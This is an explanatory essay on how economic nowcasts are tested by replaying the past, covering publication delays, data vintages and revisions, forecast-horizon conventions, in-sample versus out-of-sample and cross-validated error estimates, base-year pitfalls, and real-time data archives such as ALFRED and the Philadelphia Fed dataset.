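# Pseudo real-time evaluation of nowcasts: re-estimation windows, data vintages and short-horizon errors

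## Nowcasts, publication delays and the ways of replaying the past

A nowcast is an estimate of a quantity for the current period, or for one that has just ended, made before the official figure comes out. The word joins "now" and "forecasting", and meteorologists used it long before economists did, as Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues explain in *Now-casting and the real-time data flow* (2013). Economists need nowcasts because their statistics come late. The first official estimate of gross domestic product (GDP, the total output of an economy) appears about a month after the quarter ends in the United States and Britain, and two to three weeks later than that in the euro area. As Modugno, Reichlin and colleagues point out in *Nowcasting with Daily Data* (2012), economists have to forecast the present and even the recent past, unlike meteorologists, who already know today's weather.

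Forecasters usually test a nowcasting method by replaying the past. At each of a series of earlier dates, they re-estimate the model on the data then available and compare its predictions with the figures published later. The reliability of the result depends largely on how they define "the data then available", and definitions vary a good deal.

### A small example

Suppose that a statistical office publishes monthly exports two months late, and an index of factory output, which tends to move with exports, one month late. A forecaster wants to estimate current exports on 28 August. This is the forecast origin, the simulated date of the forecast in the test. The latest exports figure available that day describes June, and the latest output figure describes July. The month a figure describes is its reference period, which is distinct from its publication date. The numbers below are invented.

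| Reference month | Exports as published by 28 July | Exports as published by 28 August | Exports in today's data | Factory output as published by 28 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 98 | 99 | 99 | 51 |
| May | 100 | 103 | 104 | 52 |
| June | – | 101 | 98 | 50 |
| July | – | – | 97 | 47 |
| August | – | – | 95 | – |

On 28 August the two series end in different months. Forecasters call this uneven end of a dataset the ragged edge, or sometimes the jagged edge. A model that can only handle complete rows would have to discard the July output figure, the forecaster's most recent data.

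The exports figure for May is also revised, from 100 in July to 103 in August. Agencies revise figures when new source data come in, when they update seasonal adjustments and when they change definitions. Agyekum and Obese (2026) give a real example in *Forecasting in the Fog*. The first official figure for US growth in the first quarter of 2022 was -1.4 percent, the second -1.5 and the third -1.6, so the figure a forecaster saw depended on when they looked.

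A vintage is a dataset exactly as it stood on a given date. Croushore and Stark (2001) use the word in this sense in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists* and call a collection of vintages a real-time data set. The notation y(t, v) means the value for reference period t in vintage v, so y(May, 28 July) is 100 and y(May, 28 August) is 103.

Publication delays leave cells of the table empty, and revisions are a separate problem because they change cells that already hold a number. The distinction also matters outside economics. *Real-Time Estimation of COVID-19 Infections* (2021) estimates a daily infection rate, and a faithful replay has to use only the signals that had arrived by a given day, in the versions then on the server.

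### Counting horizons

On 28 August, the latest published exports figure is for June, which makes July horizon 1 and August horizon 2. July is already over and August is under way, so a prediction "two steps ahead" describes the current month.

The two horizons also differ in the data available. For July, the forecaster already has factory output and can estimate exports from it. For August, output is missing too, so the model must extrapolate both series. Mosley, Chan and Gibberd (2023) worked with this arrangement for British exports in *sparseDFM*, a guide to a software package for models that summarise many series by a few common factors. At their first forecast origin, August 2018, the latest exports figure was for June, so they predicted July and August. They attributed the smaller errors for the nearer month to the indicators that are published one month late.

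By contrast, *Nowcasting* (Giannone, Reichlin and Small, 2007) and *Real-Time Real Economic Activity* (Diebold, 2022) assign horizon 0 to the nowcast and horizon 1 to the next period. *MACROCAST* (2026), a forecasting model for US monthly data, likewise assigns horizon 0 to the month of the vintage, and its training data stop one month earlier. The month of the vintage is the first without a published value, so it is horizon 1 when the count starts from the last published value.

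Forecast horizons are easy to misread because sources number them differently. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll, covers the current quarter and the four after it, according to *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026). The Philadelphia Fed's *Forecast Error Statistics for the Survey of Professional Forecasters* label these projections from one to five steps ahead, so "one step ahead" means the current quarter. The Reserve Bank of Australia (2017) instead puts the survey's current-quarter forecast at horizon 0. In *Factor-augmented sparse MIDAS regressions with an application to nowcasting* (2023), the horizon is the number of months left until the target quarter ends, so horizons 2 and 0 refer to forecasts of the same quarter made at different dates.

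From here on, horizons 1 and 2 are the first and second reference periods after the last published value of the target. The horizon of a given quarter therefore falls when a new figure is published, not when a new calendar quarter begins. Barhoumi, Rünstler and colleagues (2008), in *Short-term forecasting of GDP using large monthly datasets*, predict each quarter's growth once a month for eight months. For the second quarter of 2007, they begin in January and finish on 1 August, with the official figure due in mid-August. In January and February, the last published quarter is the third of 2006, so the second quarter of 2007 is at horizon 3. The mid-February release brings it to horizon 2 for the predictions of March, April and May, and the mid-May release brings it to horizon 1 for those of June, July and August. Barhoumi and colleagues call the early predictions forecasts and the last one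 a backcast, because the quarter is over by August.

When the publication delay is long, quarterly data can also require predictions for two periods at once. Turkish GDP is published more than two months after the quarter ends, so the models in *Big Data Information and Nowcasting* (2021) predict both the previous quarter and the current one until the previous quarter's figure is released.

### Two problems with separate histories

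Economists studied revisions long before they paid much attention to delays. Croushore and Stark trace the research back to Zellner in 1958, Morgenstern in 1963 and Cole in 1969. Denton and Kuiper found in 1965 that preliminary data led to large forecast errors, but two decades later Trivellato and Rettore found much smaller effects. In 1991, in what Croushore and Stark call a dramatic example, Diebold and Rudebusch showed that the US index of leading indicators predicted industrial production far worse in real time than the revised data suggested. Researchers had to collect the old figures for such checks from old publications until Croushore and Stark, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, assembled a data set with a vintage for the middle of every quarter from November 1965 onwards. Researchers still rely on it. *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026), for example,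 uses its advance, second and third estimates of US GDP.

Giannone and colleagues complained that this literature dealt almost exclusively with revisions and offered little on the ragged edge, a problem that any forecaster who uses more than one series faces immediately. They first circulated their model in *Nowcasting GDP and Inflation* (Giannone, Reichlin and Small, 2005) and published the final version in 2008. It uses about two hundred monthly US series and updates the estimate of current-quarter GDP each time a block of them is released. According to Bańbura and colleagues, the Federal Reserve Board first used the model in a project that began in 2003, and other central banks followed with their own versions. These modellers needed a test that reproduced publication delays accurately, but full vintages for two hundred series did not exist, so they left out the revisions.

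### Five grades of realism

Diebold ranks ways of testing a nowcast by how closely each reproduces the position of a forecaster at the origin. His list has four grades: full-sample estimation on final revised data, expanding-sample estimation on final revised data, expanding-sample estimation on vintage data, and expanding-sample estimation on what he calls vintage information. An expanding sample has a fixed start and grows by one period at each origin. The list omits a design used in many applied papers, which imitates publication delays with final data and belongs between his second and third grades.

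| Diebold's grade | What the model receives at the 28 August origin | Name from here on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Today's figures for all months, including those after August | Full-sample fit |
| 2 | Today's figures, cut off at a common month | Final-data design |
| Not in his list | Today's figures, with exports stopped at June and output at July | Final-data design with imitated delays |
| 3 | The figures as they stood on 28 August | Vintage-data design |
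| 4 | Whatever the forecaster actually had and used that day | Live record |

Full-sample estimation uses the most information from after the forecast origin, because the model's coefficients are estimated on the whole sample. If exports slumped in the autumn, the coefficients used to "predict" August already reflect the slump.

Cutting the sample off at each forecast origin solves that problem, but a simple cut still includes figures that nobody had yet. Suppose we predict August exports in the example with the simplest rule, that exports stay at their last value. If the cut leaves every series complete through July, the rule predicts 97 against an outcome of 95 in today's data, an error of 2. If the export series ends in June, as the publication delay requires, the rule predicts 98, an error of 3. If we also use the June figure as it stood on 28 August, the rule predicts 101, an error of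 6. Revisions can just as easily make the errors larger with final data, so the three errors won't always fall in this order. Having the July figure early is a clearer advantage, because it shortens the forecast horizon from 2 to 1.

That advantage can be large where reports are slow. In *Infrastructure and methods for real-time predictions of the 2014 dengue fever season* (2015), the forecasters had to discard the last six fortnights of data because case reports from Thai provinces arrived late. To predict the same fortnight, they had to forecast seven steps ahead from the remaining data but only one step ahead from complete data. In most provinces, the forecasts from complete data were more accurate on average.

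Publication delays are easy to imitate. Barhoumi and colleagues note which values are missing at the end of the dataset on the day they download it, and impose the same gaps at every earlier origin. If the download, which ends in month T, has no value for series i at month T-h, they delete that series' value at month t-h for each origin t. Giannone and colleagues do much the same with a stylised calendar of fifteen releases a month, which they hold fixed from 1995 to 2004 on the grounds that actual release dates varied only slightly. Assuming fixed delays is reasonable for a decade of US data, but it would mislead if an agency now publishes faster than it used to, because the replay would supply figures sooner than the agency did at the time.

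A pseudo real-time exercise still uses revised data, which contain information that live forecasters did not have. The June figure of 98 includes returns that had not yet arrived in August, and when the agency re-estimates its seasonal adjustment each year, later information also affects the figures for earlier months. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026) documents a case from influenza forecasting in which a live ensemble went wrong because early figures were unreliable, while the retrospective forecasts compared with it could use consolidated data.

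A vintage-data design replaces y(t, today) with y(t, origin). Agyekum and Obese write this as an "as-of" rule that selects, for each reference period, the latest value published on or before the origin. The rule also accounts for publication delays, because it leaves out any value that had not been published by then. In *Nowcasting and aggregation* (2025), some euro-area series arrive one, two or three months late, and the vintages already reflect these delays, so the evaluation does not have to simulate them.

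Diebold observes that most people regard this grade as the gold standard, but he thinks it still makes the model look better than it would have in real time. Although the data are from the time, someone who designs a model in 2022 and replays it through the spring of 2020 already knows which indicators proved useful, how to treat pandemic-sized outliers and which estimation methods have held up since. The replay also leaves out software bugs, late runs and mistakes. His fourth grade therefore requires vintage information, which means the data, methods and judgment that people actually had. The only way to get it is to use nowcasts issued and stored at the time.

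A live record ensures that the forecaster used only information available at the time. However, it exists only for methods that somebody ran, and long records are rare. Diebold could write his study because the Philadelphia Fed had been releasing and storing one index since late 2008. Sometimes a live record is the only reliable option. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected nowcasts from language models before each official release, because such models have probably memorised the published figures for past periods and using earlier data vintages would not remove that information.

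### What "pseudo real time" means

Diebold calls his third grade, which uses vintage data, "pseudo real time" and keeps "real time" for the live record. Most applied papers use "pseudo real time" for a weaker test. Giannone and colleagues called their test "pseudo" real time because they did not have vintages for the whole panel, only data collected in March 2005, to which they applied an imitated release calendar. Barhoumi and colleagues used the phrase in the same way and kept it in the full title of the published article, *Short-term forecasting of GDP using large datasets* (Rünstler, Barhoumi and colleagues, 2009). Mosley and colleagues also use it this way, as does the Turkish study, which ignores revisions because no Turkish agency supplied ready-made vintages. Agyekum and Obese apply the phrase to any test that uses one recent vintage throughout, which they describe as the more common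 practice.

Related terms are no more reliable. *Forecasts with Bayesian vector autoregressions under real time conditions* (2020) uses "pseudo out-of-sample" for truncated final data and "real time" for vintage data, which is what Diebold calls pseudo real time. The "simulated data vintages" in *Benchmarking Econometric and Machine Learning Methodologies in Nowcasting* (2022) are historical data with artificial gaps at the end, not vintages in Croushore and Stark's sense. The description of the data is therefore a better guide to a test's design than the label. A test is a final-data design if every figure comes from a single download, even if the paper calls it something else.

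From here on, "pseudo real-time evaluation" means any test run afterwards that re-estimates the model at each past forecast origin on a reconstruction of the data available at the time. The labels "final-data" and "vintage-data" indicate which kind of reconstruction is used.

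## Why models are judged on replayed forecasts and not on full-sample fit

Diebold ranks full-sample fit last, but it is the easiest test to run. The forecaster estimates the model once on all the data and looks at the residuals, which are the gaps between the actual and fitted values. Sixty quarters of data give sixty residuals, whereas a replay needs some of those quarters for its first estimate and scores only the rest. But residuals are systematically smaller than forecast errors, because least squares picks the coefficients that make the residuals small.

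### How far the fit understates the error

Suppose a forecaster predicts growth with its past average. The sample average minimises the squared deviations within the sample, so even the true long-run mean would fit those quarters less well. But next quarter's growth will vary around the true mean, so the forecast error will include both that variation and the forecaster's error in estimating the mean.

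The effect grows with the number of coefficients, and we can calculate its exact size for a linear regression. Suppose T outcomes follow y = Xb + e, where X holds fixed values of k predictors and the errors e are uncorrelated with variance s². The forecaster uses these predictors to estimate b by least squares. The fitted values then differ from the true values Xb by He, where H = X(X'X)⁻¹X' is the matrix that projects the outcomes onto the predictors. The expected sum of squares of He is s² times the sum of H's diagonal. The diagonal sums to k, so the expected sum of squares is ks².

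The residuals are e - He. Since the estimation error He is a part of e, subtracting it reduces the expected sum of squares from Ts² to (T - k)s², an average of s²(1 - k/T). For new outcomes at the same predictor values, with fresh errors e*, the prediction errors are e* - He. Because e* is independent of e, the same estimation error now adds to the expected sum of squares instead of reducing it, giving (T + k)s², an average of s²(1 + k/T).

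With 60 observations and 20 coefficients, the averages are 0.67s² and 1.33s², so the fit understates the squared error by half and the root mean squared error by 29 percent.

| Coefficients, with T = 60 | Average squared residual | Average squared error on new outcomes | First as a share of second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97s² | 1.03s² | 94% |
| 10 | 0.83s² | 1.17s² | 71% |
| 20 | 0.67s² | 1.33s² | 50% |
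| 40 | 0.33s² | 1.67s² | 20% |

This understatement affects the choice between models because it grows with the number of coefficients. Suppose ten of the twenty predictors have true coefficients of zero. The model with all twenty has a lower in-sample error than the model with only the ten useful ones (0.67 against 0.83) but a higher forecast error (1.33 against 1.17).

Sixty quarters is a realistic sample. Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn (2025) report in *GDP Nowcasting Performance of Traditional Econometric Models vs Machine-Learning Algorithms* that more than half of the world's countries have fewer than 100 observations of GDP, and that the longest series have about 300. They compared seven econometric models with eleven machine-learning algorithms on six countries and found that the flexible, nonlinear algorithms generally did worse out of sample than simpler models. They attribute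 this to overfitting, though they also suggest that the data may contain little nonlinearity.

If this were the only problem, a forecaster could solve it without a replay by applying a penalty to the full-sample fit. Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Comment*, derive the same result for errors with a variance of one, where the two sums of squares differ by 2k on average. They note that this gap motivated the penalty for each coefficient in Akaike's information criterion, a standard formula for comparing models.

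### Searching and drifting

The formula describes one model, chosen in advance. Forecasters usually try many models and keep the best, so the winning fit is also partly due to luck. Hansen and Timmermann simulated this with 50 observations of pure noise and a pool of unrelated predictors. They estimated every model with a given number of predictors and compared the best one with the true model, which has no predictors. They recorded how often the best model won by a margin that a single model would reach 5 percent of the time. With 25 predictors in the pool, the best in-sample fit reached this margin more than 70 percent of the time. For models with one predictor, this is close to the chance that at least one of 25 independent tries succeeds, which is 1 - 0.95²⁵, or 72 percent.

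Such false successes became much rarer when they took the coefficients from a separate sample. With four predictors per model, they needed a pool of 20 predictors, which gives 4,845 different models, before the best model had even a 5 percent chance of clearing the margin. Estimation error now counts against the larger model, so it needs more luck to clear the margin.

The formula also relies on the coefficients being the same in the new data as in the old. Suppose instead that exports respond one for one to an indicator for 30 quarters and then stop responding, and that the indicator and the noise both have variance s². Ignoring sampling error, least squares on all 60 quarters gives a coefficient of about 0.5 and an average squared residual of 1.25s². At the end of quarter 30, however, a forecaster has a coefficient of 1 and can expect a squared error of 2s² in the next quarter. If the forecaster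 re-estimates every quarter on all the data so far, the coefficient drifts down, and the squared error averages about 1.5s² over the last 30 quarters. The replay also shows when the method failed, which Hansen and Timmermann count among the main reasons for running one on unstable relationships.

### The case for using the whole sample

Some econometricians think that the profession trusts replayed forecasts too much. Inoue and Kilian (2002) argue in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability* that when a variable appears to predict exchange rates or stock returns in the full sample but fails out of sample, the out-of-sample result is often the wrong one. Researchers in economics and finance commonly conclude instead that the full-sample result was spurious.

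Overfitting is not in itself a reason to prefer out-of-sample tests. Useless variables do improve the in-sample fit, but the critical values of the ordinary t-test and F-test (the thresholds for calling a result significant) already allow for the improvement expected by chance. Searching through many variables invalidates those thresholds, but it also invalidates the thresholds for out-of-sample tests, since a researcher who has seen the result of a replay can try another predictor before publishing. The same problem arises without any deliberate search when several researchers each try a different variable and journals publish the successes.

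With thresholds adjusted for the search, in-sample and out-of-sample tests are equally reliable when there is no relationship to find. The choice then depends on power, the probability of detecting a relationship that exists, and in-sample tests have the advantage of using more data. Inoue and Kilian calculated the power of several tests for a single persistent predictor, using large-sample theory and simulation. The in-sample tests were more powerful at every strength of relationship and every split of the sample they tried. When they allowed for a search over two predictors, the one-sided t-test was still always more powerful than the out-of-sample tests, but the F-test was sometimes less powerful than those with an expanding window.

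More surprisingly, they argue that if a variable predicts the target in only part of the sample, a full-sample F-test will still detect it, given enough data, whereas an out-of-sample test may miss it. They acknowledge one exception, a coefficient that switches sign exactly halfway through the sample so that the two halves cancel out, but regard it as a curiosity. In the version published in 2005, they also reject a badly specified benchmark model as an explanation for the pattern.

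Diebold and Roberto Mariano devised a test to compare two sets of forecasts. Researchers later used it to compare models, by splitting the sample and generating artificial forecasts from each model. In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold (2015) objects to this use, arguing that full-sample procedures are simpler and more compelling for comparing models and that splitting the sample wastes data. He concedes that data mining may be less likely to produce misleadingly good results in a replay.

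Hansen and Timmermann put the objection in exact terms. In a second article, *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, they compare a small regression with a larger one that adds q predictors. Take the small model's sum of squared forecast errors in the replay, subtract the larger model's, and divide by the error variance. For one-step forecasts with errors of constant variance, the result in large samples is

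W(full sample) - W(initial sample) + q log ρ

Here W is the Wald statistic, which measures how far the added coefficients are from zero relative to their uncertainty, and ρ is the share of the data set aside for the first estimate. The logarithm is negative, so the last term is a penalty for the extra coefficients.

Suppose the larger model adds one predictor and the replay starts halfway through the sample, which makes the penalty 0.69. A full-sample W of 6 is significant at the 5 percent level, where the threshold is 3.84. If W was 3 when the replay began, the larger model wins by 6 - 3 - 0.69 = 2.31. If W was already 6, the larger model loses by 0.69, although the full-sample evidence is the same. The replay does not count evidence from before it started, which reduces the test's power. Hansen and Timmermann calculate that starting the replay three quarters of the way through the sample,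 rather than one quarter, loses as much power as discarding 42 percent of the data.

### Why nowcasters replay anyway

These arguments are sound for testing whether a relationship exists in the population, that is, whether its coefficient would differ from zero with unlimited data. Inoue and Kilian say explicitly that choosing a forecasting model is a different problem, because a forecaster may do better with a model that is wrong.

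Adding a predictor to a regression adds about s²/T to the expected squared forecast error, because its coefficient has to be estimated. Suppose the predictor would reduce the squared error by 0.01s² if its true coefficient were known. With 60 observations, estimation adds 0.017s², so the forecaster should leave the predictor out. With 200 observations, it adds only 0.005s², so the forecaster should include it. A full-sample test with enough power would correctly reject a zero coefficient, but including the predictor on that basis would make forecasts worse when only 60 observations are available for estimation.

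Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, built a theory of forecast comparison around this second question. They allow for models that are wrong in various ways and keep the estimation error in the comparison, however long the replay runs. They therefore test a forecasting method, including its estimation window. Hansen and Timmermann accept this as a good reason to compare forecasts out of sample.

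Full-sample fit also leaves out the error from predicting indicators that are not yet available. In the exports example, a full-sample regression uses August factory output to fit August exports, but a forecaster on 28 August has to predict that output first. If the coefficient on output is b and the output forecast error has variance v, this adds b²v to the expected squared error on exports, assuming that the output forecast error is unrelated to the regression error. Some replays omit this term too. Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn re-estimate their models through time but assume that every indicator is complete at the end of the quarter, so their reported errors exclude the error from filling gaps.

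Data revisions cause a similar problem. A Wald statistic computed on today's data describes relationships among the revised figures, but the forecaster had only the figures available at the time. There may also be no fixed list of coefficients to test if the routine reselects its indicators each month or fills the ragged edge with a separate model. A replay can run the whole routine and score its forecasts.

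The objections about power and data mining still apply. In *Opening the Black Box*, Attolico (2025) nowcasts Singapore's GDP using 134 quarters of data and replays the last 26, which include the pandemic. The better models' errors were 40 to 60 percent smaller than the benchmarks', a large enough gap to notice in a short replay. But if an indicator improved the nowcast by only 5 percent, a model that included it could easily do worse over 26 quarters than one that didn't, and that would be poor evidence that the indicator was useless.

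Replaying forecasts does not rule out data mining. A forecaster who replays fifty variants and reports the best has used the test period to choose the model. The forecaster can also choose when the test period starts, and Hansen and Timmermann found that picking the most favourable split of the sample can more than quadruple a 5 percent rate of false positives. They recommend reporting the full-sample fit next to the out-of-sample results, because a model that predicts well but fits badly probably did so by luck.

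### Cross-validation on shuffled periods

Cross-validation is an obvious compromise, since every period is scored, but never by a model estimated on that period. The forecaster usually shuffles the periods into, say, ten groups, estimates the model on nine of them, predicts the tenth, and repeats until every group has been predicted. Sixty quarters give sixty prediction errors, each from a model estimated on 54 quarters.

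Cross-validation was designed for independent observations, which neighbouring months are not. When August is held out, July and September stay in the estimation sample, and anything unusual that lasted all summer helps the model to predict August. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, show that this need not matter for purely autoregressive models, which predict a series from its own past values, provided that the errors are uncorrelated and the process is stationary, meaning that its behaviour doesn't change over time. If each row of the dataset contains the outcome and all the lags that matter, only uncorrelated noise is left over, and the forecaster can shuffle the rows. In simulations for the working-paper version, Bergmeir and colleagues found that cross-validation compared favourably with out-of-sample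 evaluation.

A forecaster can check the condition on the errors. The software that implements the method tests the residuals for leftover correlation, and according to the documentation on Quantargo, cross-validated errors can be too low if any remains. In his announcement, R-bloggers' *cross validation for time series* (2016), Hyndman recommends the method for models whose predictors are lagged values of the target. This excludes most nowcasting models, which are designed to use other indicators.

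Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, disputes the result even for autoregressions. Cross-validation estimates the error correctly only if the prediction for a held-out period is uncorrelated with that period's noise. In an autoregression, a shock in August affects September and later months. Those months are in the estimation sample, so the shock also affects the estimated coefficient and therefore the prediction for August. The resulting bias can differ between models and change their ranking, though it disappears as the sample grows. Lusompa's proof doesn't establish the size of the bias, and a statistician's post on cross-validation in general, *How big problem it is that cross-validation is biased?* (2023), argues that such biases are often negligible. The bias is exactly zero when the held-out period is the last in the sample, as it is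 for every one-step forecast in a replay, because there are no later months through which its shock could affect the estimated coefficient.

Drift is probably a greater danger in practice. Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, simulated autoregressions with slowly changing coefficients and compared how well eight schemes estimated the error on future data. Shuffled cross-validation was the most accurate when the coefficients stayed fixed, but its accuracy fell fastest as they began to change. It was also the least accurate on daily prices of the S&P 500 stocks from 1990 to 2015, where it differed from schemes that respect time order by around 10 percent of the estimated error. *Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Models* reports similar results for 174 real series, with cross-validation in unshuffled blocks working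 for stationary series and repeated out-of-sample tests being more accurate for the others.

Even if relationships were stable, a shuffled sample could not reproduce a ragged edge, because which figures are missing depends on the forecast date, and a shuffled sample has no forecast date. If August is held out, its row still contains August factory output, and the estimation sample contains exports for September and October. We could delete August output, but a model that fills gaps would then interpolate between July and September, which nobody could do on 28 August. To prevent this, we would have to delete everything published after that day, and do the same for each held-out month with its own forecast date, which amounts to a replay.

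Forecasters can still use validation inside a replay to choose settings, such as how strongly to shrink the coefficients, as long as they use only data from before the origin. At each origin, Attolico chooses the settings using a validation window at the end of the data available so far, then tests the model on the next quarter.

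## Reconstructing what was known on each past date

A replay needs a separate dataset for every forecast origin. The forecaster builds each one in the same order:

1. Fix the day of the month on which the nowcast is due.
2. List how long each series takes to come out after its reference period ends.
3. If an archive exists, load the vintage of that day. If not, take today's data and blank out every figure that was not yet out.
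4. Calculate growth rates, seasonal adjustments and any filled-in gaps from the remaining figures only.
5. Re-estimate the model, store its predictions and move to the next origin.

The chosen day should match how people will use the nowcast. Agyekum and Obese place each origin on the day the latest month's consumer price index first came out. Croushore and Stark chose mid-quarter vintages because the Survey of Professional Forecasters collects its forecasts then.

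The fourth step is easy to get wrong. If a forecaster seasonally adjusts the whole series before cutting it off at each origin, the adjusted figures for 2017 will partly reflect the seasonal pattern of 2018 and 2019.

### The as-of rule

As before, y(t, v) is the value for reference period t in the vintage of date v. For a forecast origin τ, the as-of rule is

y(t | τ) = y(t, v\*), where v\* is the latest date v ≤ τ on which the agency published a value for t.

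If no such date exists, the cell stays empty. Here is an invented index of quarterly output, with reference periods in rows and publication dates in columns.

| Reference quarter | 30 January | 30 April | 30 July | 30 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth, last year | 97 | 97 | 97 | 106.7 |
| First | – | 99 | 98 | 107.8 |
| Second | – | – | 100 | 110.0 |
| Third | – | – | – | 112.2 |

Each column is a vintage. For an origin of 15 September, the rule selects the July column, which contains 97, 98 and 100 but no value yet for the third quarter. The third quarter is therefore horizon 1 and the fourth is horizon 2. The diagonal (97, 99, 100, 112.2) is the series of first releases.

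A row records the successive estimates of one figure, which can differ widely. In *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Data Bank*, Croushore and Stark (2000) trace the estimates of US output growth for the first quarter of 1977. The first estimate was an annual rate of 5.2 percent. It rose to 7.5 percent within three months and to 9.6 percent in late 1980, fell to 5.6 percent in the February 1986 vintage, and stood at 5.0 percent in May 2000. A replay of 1981 using the May 2000 data would therefore use 5.0 percent where forecasters at the time had 9.6 percent.

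If the nowcast goes out at 8:00 and the agency publishes at 8:30 on the same day, the "on or before" rule admits data that was not yet available, so the origin should be the day before. The rule also picks values cell by cell, so it mixes vintages if a new one starts later than the old one. Suppose the October release above had left out last year's fourth quarter. The rule would fill that cell with 97 from July and put it next to 107.8 from October, which would look like growth of 11 percent. It is safer to take every value from the latest column available at the origin, even if some early periods are lost.

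### The base-year error

The October column is higher than the others because the agency has changed its base year. Statistical agencies measure real output in the prices of a base year, which they move forward from time to time. In the example, the change multiplies every level by 1.10.

The July release puts second-quarter output at 100, and the October release puts it at 110. True growth in the third quarter is 2 percent, so the October release puts third-quarter output at 110 × 1.02 = 112.2. A forecaster who uses the first release for each quarter divides 112.2 by 100 and gets growth of 12.2 percent. Using the October figures for both quarters, 112.2 divided by 110 gives the correct 2 percent.

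Every growth rate, difference or moving average must therefore come from a single column, even when the revisions are ordinary ones. The July column gives a ratio of 100/98 for the second quarter, or growth of about 2 percent, but combining first releases from different columns gives 100/99, or about 1 percent. A forecaster who wants a series of first-release growth rates should calculate the latest growth rate within each column and collect the results. The Philadelphia Fed's full vintages are in levels, but its *Data Files* of first, second and third releases avoid the problem by giving growth rates for every variable that trends.

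The error could have occurred many times with US GDP data. The FRED Blog's *What can ALFRED do for you?* reports eight comprehensive updates between 1991 and 2023, each with a new reference year.

The size of the apparent revisions is a useful check. According to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2023), the mean absolute revision to annualized quarterly GDP growth, from the first estimate to the latest, is 1.2 percentage points. Revisions to growth over a whole year can be larger in exceptional cases, but the largest that Croushore and Stark found in about 35 years of data was a little over 3.5 points. Agyekum and Obese report revisions to year-on-year GDP growth with a standard deviation of 4.5 points and a maximum of 15.1.

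They attribute the largest revisions to a benchmark update in 2023, but the numbers look more like growth rates calculated from levels with different base years. Their sample starts in 2000 and covers five changes of reference year. Each change would distort year-on-year growth for four quarters, affecting about a fifth of the sample. Moving the reference year forward by four years raises real GDP by about 8 percent if prices rise by 2 percent a year. First-release growth would then be about 1.6 points too high on average, and the average revision they report is -1.8 points. For a price index, a later reference year lowers the levels, so the error should have the opposite sign. Their average revision to inflation in consumer spending prices is positive, at 1.4 points.

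Agyekum and Obese chose year-on-year growth to avoid jumps in the level, but that works only if the current and year-earlier figures come from the same vintage. If their real-time forecasts also used these growth rates, part of the difference they found between real-time and revised data is due to changes of base year rather than revisions.

A similar risk arises in *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data*, which joins first releases of GDP into one series and compares each value with the peak of the previous one to six quarters. If the base year changes within the series, the change looks like a sudden boom and can hide an actual fall from an earlier peak. The paper describes no adjustment for this.

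Rescaling old vintages to the new base only partly solves the problem, because under the fixed-weight method BEA used before 1996, changing the base year also changed growth rates, often considerably for years far from the base. Since 1996, BEA has calculated real GDP with chain weights, so a new reference year does not affect growth rates. To compare two vintages, Croushore and Stark subtract the average difference between their logarithms, which removes the jump in level but keeps the changes in growth.

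### Archives of old figures

ALFRED is the archive of FRED, the public database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Whenever the bank updates a series in FRED, ALFRED keeps the previous version, and users can retrieve the data as of any date. The FRED Blog's *ALFRED at 15* (2021) gives the example of US payrolls for January 2008, which showed a loss of 17,000 jobs as of 1 February 2008, a loss of 22,000 as of 7 March, and a gain of 11,000 as of March 2021.

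ALFRED's main gap is in early vintages. The St. Louis Fed has added some, but a series generally has vintages only from the day it joined FRED. In the bank's list of releases, the earliest date is February 2013 for the accounts of the Bank of Japan and July 2019 for a set of average prices. A series with fifty years of observations may therefore have only a few years of vintages, and forecasters should check this before choosing their indicators. Some series hardly need vintages. Agyekum and Obese used a single download for the gap between long and short Treasury yields, which nobody revises, while their payroll figures changed about 13 times each on average.

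For longer histories, forecasters can use the Philadelphia Fed's *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, begun by Croushore and Stark. Many variables now have monthly vintages as well as the original quarterly ones. The bank updates the files at the end of each month, and in March 2025 it added 24 series on gross domestic income, which measures the economy through incomes instead of spending. Quarterly vintages can miss recent releases that a monthly nowcast would have used. For a nowcast made on 20 January, the latest quarterly vintage is from mid-November and lacks everything published since.

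The definition of a variable can also change between vintages. The headline output series is GNP in vintages up to the end of 1991 and GDP in vintages from February 1992. Croushore and Stark warn that the difference between the two is persistent, not random.

For models with many indicators, the St. Louis Fed's *FRED-MD and FRED-QD* provide ready-made files of monthly and quarterly US series. FRED-MD vintages run from August 1999 to the present, with a new file each month, while FRED-QD vintages start only in May 2018. One file replaces more than a hundred separate requests to ALFRED, but it shows the data as of a single date in the month, so it cannot reproduce a nowcast that changes from day to day.

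The European Central Bank keeps a real-time database for the euro area, with vintages starting in 2001. The vintages follow the dates of the bank's regular bulletins rather than each statistical release, so a nowcast dated between two bulletins has to use the vintage from the earlier bulletin.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) provides the widest country coverage. Fernandez, Koenig and Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy (2012), in *Real-Time Historical Dataset Enhances Accuracy of Economic Analyses*, describe its revisions database as the most comprehensive international one, with monthly and quarterly data for member countries and vintages from January 1999. To extend it further back, they copied 13 quarterly variables for 26 countries from printed OECD publications for 1962 to 1998. They released the result as a preliminary version that might still contain minor errors.

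Epidemiologists have the same problem, with delays of days instead of months. The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University stores many disease indicators under two dates, the day a value describes and the day that version appeared. Users can apply the as-of rule by requesting the data as they stood on a given day. The stored versions of the group's COVID-19 indicators begin in 2020 at the earliest.

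An archive is a reconstruction and can contain mistakes. When Croushore and Stark could not establish when a figure had been published, they omitted it until they were sure, so their vintages may contain slightly less data than forecasters had. Archives can also contain typing errors. The Philadelphia Fed's *Changes to the Real-Time Data Set* records that, until March 2003, six quarterly vintages from 1996 and 1997 had business investment for one quarter of 1987 at 533.8 instead of 553.8. This understated the level by almost 4 percent and would have produced a false slump followed by a false recovery.

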